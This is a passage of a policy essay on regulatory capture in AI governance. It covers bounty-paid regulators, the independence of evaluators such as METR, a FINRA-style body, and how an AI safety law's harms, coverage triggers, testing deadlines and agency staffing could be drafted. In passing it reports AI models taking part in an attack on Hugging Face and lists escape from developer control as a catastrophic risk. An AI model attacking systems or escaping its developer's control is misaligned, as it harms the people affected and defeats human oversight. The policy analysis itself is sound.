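A regulator paid by bounty does better to buy no tools, because good ones would deter its clients from unsafe conduct and leave it nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend "vigilant incentives", under which regulators are paid unless the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct.

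In their simulations, regulators and developers copied whoever was doing well. Even with vigilant incentives, some regulators stopped investing once developers had behaved well for a while, and unsafe conduct returned. A government that regulated developers directly, with tools of the same quality, deterred unsafe conduct more reliably, but it also slowed developers down when the risk was too small to justify the delay. Private regulators caused less of this delay because they gave up on tools that earned them nothing.

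We can learn little about capture from the model, because Bova and colleagues don't include it. They concede that a developer's rewards for approval could outweigh anything the government pays. They add that a captured regulator could be worse than none, since officials might believe that somebody was watching. The model also matches developers with regulators instead of letting developers choose, so it leaves out the main objection to regulatory markets. In this respect it resembles the Gujarat experiment more than the market that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

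A simple extension shows how much capture could matter. Let g be the government's payment, c the cost of good tools, b what a developer would give the regulator for looking away, and d the chance that the government discovers a missed violation. An alert regulator earns g − c. One that looks away earns b and keeps the government's payment if nobody finds out, so its expected income is b + (1 − d)g. Staying alert pays at least as well when

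d × g ≥ c + b

If a private regulator's tools cost $1 million, the developer offers it no side payment, and the government is certain to discover any violations it misses, the government has to pay the regulator $1 million. If the developer offers the regulator $2 million in future business and the government discovers only half of the missed violations, the government has to pay $6 million for the same tools to be used. The government also needs its own experts to discover any missed violations. Private regulators therefore can't replace a competent public agency, and Bova and colleagues, Hadfield and Clark all agree on this.

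### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators that AI developers use today work without any such agency behind them. METR has said that it relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it accepts free model access and computing credits. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, and that METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

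Computing credits are a weaker financial tie than a fee of the same size, because METR can't pay salaries with them. But METR couldn't have done the same work without OpenAI's help. A developer that disliked a report could refuse access next time, which would have much the same effect as dismissing the evaluator.

Critics also point to personal ties. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and many people who know how to test frontier models learned how at companies that build them. A former job is weaker evidence of influence than a current financial interest. Barnes's time at OpenAI also doesn't support the claim by the website Hot Air that evaluators are tied to Anthropic in particular.

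Consulting firms can have larger conflicts of interest. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Anthropic's Claude model and the two companies would sell services together. If a firm in that position also evaluated Anthropic's safety, a harsh report could cost the firm far more than the audit fee. AB 1405 would forbid such an audit if the relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the firm's independence. The partnership doesn't show that Accenture would go easy on Anthropic, but the rule is meant for relationships like this one.

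Dario Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees, would solve a different problem, which is that an outsider who sees only the finished model can miss a warning that staff discussed months earlier. An embedded evaluator could read that discussion, and would find out if the developer had run a test five times and reported the best result. But if the developer selects these evaluators and can remove them, they will know that a damaging report could end their work there.

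Daily contact with a company can affect even evaluators it didn't choose, as has happened in banking. American bank examiners have long worked inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, even though the banks hadn't picked them, didn't pay their salaries and couldn't fire them. Kwak's idea of cultural capture fits this case well. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, but it would move people who have just learned how a company works.

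### A FINRA for AI

Another plan discussed in 2026 would model an AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to join. Members fund it through fees, and it can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rule changes.

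Requiring every developer to join a single body prevents them from choosing a more lenient regulator. It also brings back the risk of capture that regulatory markets were meant to reduce. If a leading developer persuaded an AI version of FINRA to require a three-month test, every developer would have to comply, and a lagging one could not switch to another regulator.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had this kind of trouble when it both ran and policed the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Two years later the SEC found that the association had failed to police the dealers properly and had given them too much influence over its work. The association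 had to reform its governance and spend another $100 million on enforcement.

An AI body might be easier for its members to dominate than FINRA is. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can usually offend one of them without much risk. A body for frontier developers might have six large members. If one paid a third of the budget, the staff would feel pressure when it complained. Government could reduce this dependence by setting the fees itself and making them compulsory, so that a developer couldn't withhold money after a bad report.

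### Who chooses, who pays and who can dismiss

These arrangements often get the same label, "independent", although they give the company under examination very different amounts of power.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market | The developer, from a licensed list | Mainly the developer | The developer, by switching, or the government |
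| Ball's certification | The developer, if it takes part | Probably the developer | The developer, by switching, or the government |
| S.B. 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Usually the developer | The developer; the state can only end the designation |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The bond issuer | The bond issuer | The bond issuer |
| Gujarat's experimental audits | A lottery | A central pool | Not the factory |
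| METR's current evaluations | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors, with free credits from the developer | The developer, by refusing access |
| A body like FINRA | Nobody, since membership is compulsory | All members | The government |

Payment may matter less than the other two, though it gets the most public attention. METR's case shows that an evaluator can refuse a developer's fees and still depend on the developer's goodwill. A developer's money does little harm if it comes from a compulsory levy and the developer has no say in which evaluator receives it.

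Taking all three powers away from developers wouldn't end lobbying. Somebody would still have to decide which evaluators could enter the lottery and what counted as a competent test. A leading developer could ask for rules that only evaluators familiar with its methods would meet, and evaluators already in the lottery would have reasons to keep competitors out.

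## How can an AI safety law be written to leave less to lobby for?

Suppose a legislature passes an AI law with one operative sentence: "The agency shall ensure that advanced AI is safe and may impose any requirement it finds necessary." Officials would then decide which harms count, who has to comply, how safe is safe enough and how long approval takes, and firms could lobby them over each decision. If the legislature settled some of these matters itself, firms would lobby legislators about them instead, and officials would be less able to respond to unforeseen dangers. Whether that is a good trade depends on the decision, so it makes sense to redraft the sentence a piece at a time.

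### Naming the harms

The redraft could begin:

> "The agency shall limit the risk that an AI model kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control."

Lawyers who want to review AI-drafted wills would have no reason to lobby this agency, but developers would have a strong reason to lobby the legislature for a short list. One such list, in a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of AI). In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) calls this narrow scope defensible because these risks could cause catastrophes. She also calls it convenient because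 it leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which are behind most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell AI products.

Firms can also lobby over definitions. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill would make companies report certain incidents and let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it excludes incidents during "structured testing" and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Leaving definitions to officials can also be slow. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and that four years later the definition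 of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

An agency limited to a fixed list of dangers can't act on others, such as a model that manipulates an election. The legislature could restore some flexibility with an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A competitor could lobby for such an order, but would gain less if the order expired after 30 days unless a court extended it.

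### Deciding who has to comply

The next piece of the redraft sets the trigger:

> "This law applies to any group of companies under common control that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year."

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI law should target large developers, not particular models or uses. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product risky. An AI developer could likewise cause harm without releasing a dangerous model, for example by letting a foreign government steal a powerful training method.

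Regulating the company also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. If developers have to report on safety every six months, the leading one gains nothing from persuading officials that its latest update is too minor to report. Officials would still have to decide what counts as a new model for any duty that applies at release, such as testing.

Most current laws use compute thresholds, which still require someone to decide what computation counts. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data. The model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 only if generating the data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same problem for failed training runs and for models that keep learning after release. They expect companies to exploit the ambiguity, and regulators to spend time auditing training records without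 making anyone safer.

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities is closer to what the law is meant to prevent. But if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about AI risks.

A revenue threshold spares small companies but misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell. Dean Ball addresses this problem in a draft statute that he explains in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. It would require companies that spend heavily on research to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and companies with many users to disclose how they want their models to behave. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, would have only the first duty. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots,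 would probably have only the second.

Spending triggers have their own weakness because a developer slightly above the threshold can gain by getting under it. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a developer that planned to spend $1.02 billion on research could cut its budget to $999 million, giving up $21 million of research to avoid $50 million in compliance costs. It could also relabel some research as product support. Splitting the work among subsidiaries is easier to prevent, so the redraft counts companies under common control together.

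| Trigger | What firms could lobby to change | Who might want the change | What the trigger misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Which calculations count | Developers just above the line | Small models with dangerous abilities |
| Capability | Which test counts, and what score | Any developer whose rival does worse on another test | Dangers that nobody has looked for |
| Revenue | Which sales count as AI sales | Large companies that sell AI as part of other products | Rich laboratories without products |
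| Research spending | What counts as research | Developers near the line | Dangerous models that are cheap to make |

How a law combines its thresholds affects how much lobbying a firm needs to do to avoid coverage. The Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and it earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer could escape by getting either threshold raised, but would need to get both raised if meeting one were enough for coverage. Anthropic's framework mixes the two approaches by requiring a large training run and either high revenue or high research spending.

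Someone also has to update the law's trigger. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below its compute threshold as posing a systemic risk, so a leading developer could ask it to designate a trailing competitor's model. CSIS describes a slower method that California considered for S.B. 53 but dropped. The attorney general could have reported that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, but only the legislature could have brought them under the law. Rivals would have found this harder to exploit, but a dangerous small developer might have operated for a year or more before the legislature acted.

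Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. A spending trigger is therefore safest while only expensive models are dangerous.

### Stating the result

The third piece says what developers must achieve:

> "A covered developer may release a model that gives working help with a biological weapon in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts under the agency's published test. The developer may use any method to meet this limit. Until the agency has a reliable test for the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control, the developer shall publish and follow a plan for reducing them."

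The leader can no longer profit by getting its own answer filter made compulsory. But the agency also can't require a particular safeguard, even when it has good evidence that the safeguard works better than others.

Lobbying would move to the test and to what counts as an adequate plan. Under OpenAI's framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. CAISI would write the methods with developers and rely partly on measurements they supplied. Khan thinks this would give the industry more lasting influence than the statute itself, since whoever defines the measurement decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs industry's expertise but wants published methods, independent checks and a public body with the final say.

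### When the agency misses its deadline

If the law sets a deadline for testing and specifies what happens when officials miss it, an agency can't keep a lagging developer's model off the market by never testing it.

Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before their release, but couldn't block them. If it ran out of time because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November 2026, is stricter in one respect. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before release. But they too could release the model if the government missed its 30-day deadline, which could be extended once by another 30 days.

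The agency's staffing then largely determines what the rule does. Let S be the number of specialists, D the days each works in a year, and W the days of specialist work that one test needs. The agency can complete

S × D / W

tests a year. Suppose each specialist works 220 days, a test takes 440 days of specialist work, and developers submit 24 models a year. The table compares an agency of 40 specialists with one that has lost ten of them.

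| | 40 specialists | 30 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed in a year | 20 | 15 |
| Models released untested, if a missed deadline permits release | 4 | 9 |
| Models still waiting after a year, if it doesn't | 4 | 9 |
| Wait for a model that joins the queue at that point | 2.4 months | 7.2 months |

If a developer can release its model when the agency misses a deadline, an understaffed agency helps any developer that fears a bad result. If the developer has to keep waiting, understaffing helps a company whose best model is already on sale while its rivals wait. Either kind of developer could lobby for a smaller agency budget, which would attract much less attention than lobbying for a weaker rule. It could also hire ten of the specialists the agency needs. At $1 million each, that would cost $10 million a year and wouldn't count as lobbying.

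Khan estimates that the June House draft implies funding of about $100 million a year. She expects the agency to have more trouble hiring experts than getting enough computing power, because developers can pay experts more. She objects to OpenAI's default because the rule would bind least when the agency was most overloaded. She suggests either funding that keeps pace with the work or a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary rush, but not with a permanent shortage of specialists.

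Deadlines can also lead officials to hurry, as they may have done at the Food and Drug Administration. The redraft therefore uses a default between full release and no release:

> "The agency shall finish each test within 30 days, and may extend this once by 30 days. If it has not finished by then, the developer may supply the model to vetted customers until it does."

If the law let developers supply a model to vetted customers while it awaited testing, the market leader would gain less from delaying a rival, and fewer people could misuse an untested model. But customers would lobby to be on the vetted list, and open-weight developers would have to keep their weights private while they waited.

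### Reasons and expiry dates

The last piece of the redraft deals with how the agency explains and revises its decisions:

> "The agency shall publish the evidence and reasons for each decision, leaving out details that would help someone do harm. It shall invite public comment before changing a test, and shall review every test at least once every two years. A test stays in force until the agency replaces it."

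When an agency publishes its reasons, an unexplained favour is harder to hide, and outsiders get some of the evidence that Carpenter and Moss would require to prove capture. Publishing its reasons also slows the agency down and gives large legal departments more to challenge in court. An agency's reply to a comment also doesn't mean that the comment changed anything. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

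A review keeps an outdated test from surviving through neglect. An automatic expiry date would be riskier, because opponents of the test would only have to block its renewal. Companies also have to lobby repeatedly to keep a temporary favour. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each renewal gave legislators a chance to collect from the companies that used the credit, as in McChesney's theory of rent extraction.

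An expiry date may suit an override of state laws better than it suits a safety duty. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June House draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, unless Congress renewed the override. Ball's draft also limits its override to three years but makes its disclosure duties permanent. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states before federal tests exist, neither set of rules will work for a while. Developers would then gain from every month the agency spent writing its tests. Congress could remove this incentive for delay by starting the override only once the tests were in use.

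### Money and staff

Even a well-worded law helps little if firms can influence the officials who apply it, so people who design agencies have proposed several safeguards. The evidence for these safeguards comes from other industries and is uneven.

An agency funded by fees can become dependent on the firms that pay them, even though independent funding is meant to protect it from both legislators and companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the American savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of the office's budget. A Senate inquiry found that the office had repeatedly identified serious problems at the bank and failed to act before it collapsed in 2008. The fees may not have caused that failure, but a compulsory levy would be safer if an AI developer couldn't escape it by choosing another regulator, as savings banks could.

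A 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors gives better evidence about how a regulator's resources affect its strictness. State and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same American banks, and the federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often. Agarwal and his co-authors attributed part of the difference to resources and found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking.

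Other research on such jobs is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and his co-authors found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because this showed off their skill. Neither study tested a ban on taking such jobs.

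OpenAI's framework would have AI researchers serve temporary terms in government, but Khan notes that it has no specific rules on conflicts of interest or later employment. A ban on working for a developer for a year after leaving would reduce the value of a promised job, but it might also put off applicants. If the agency lost ten of its 40 specialists as a result, nine models a year would go untested instead of four. Barring officials from decisions about their former or likely future employers would probably deter fewer recruits, though the agency would need enough specialists to replace them on those cases.

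### Who meets officials, and who brings evidence

Public logs of meetings make lobbying visible. After the 2008 financial crisis, American agencies published logs of their meetings about the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec counted the meetings and found that about 93 per cent were with financial companies, their trade associations and their law firms. Her count doesn't show whether publishing the logs changed the rule.

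In written consultations on AI, by contrast, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses in comments of the same length, and relied much more on laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies submit informal arguments and leave the legal ones to their associations.

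The researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of organisation. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that hadn't yet passed peer review, compared with 38 per cent for universities.

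Individuals contributed little of this evidence. The researchers left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 per cent of them from individuals, and the remaining individuals cited fewer sources than any other group. The study can't show whether citations persuaded anybody, because many of the consultations haven't led to a rule.

A publicly funded advocate could speak for people who lack the time or expertise to take part. Many American states pay one to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller examined hundreds of these cases and reported in 2014 that regulators allowed companies lower returns where consumers had an advocate. This is encouraging, but states that create advocates may differ in other ways, and arguing for a lower return is easier than arguing for a particular safety test. An AI advocate would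 also need access to developers' unpublished results, because civil society groups already cite plenty of published research.

### Checking rules for harm to competition

A competition authority could review each proposed safety rule and ask whether another rule would achieve the same result with less harm to small firms. It might find, for example, that a four-week test catches everything a three-month test does. But developers could lobby the authority too, and a review that considered only competition might weaken a rule whose safety benefits justified the burden on firms.

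From 1995, Australian governments reviewed about 1,800 laws and were supposed to keep a restriction on competition only if its benefits exceeded its costs and nothing less restrictive would work. The federal government paid states for making progress. In 2005 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated that changes in infrastructure industries, partly due to the wider programme, had raised national output by 2.5 per cent. That estimate did not isolate the effect of reviewing laws, and it is little evidence of whether such reviews would improve safety rules.
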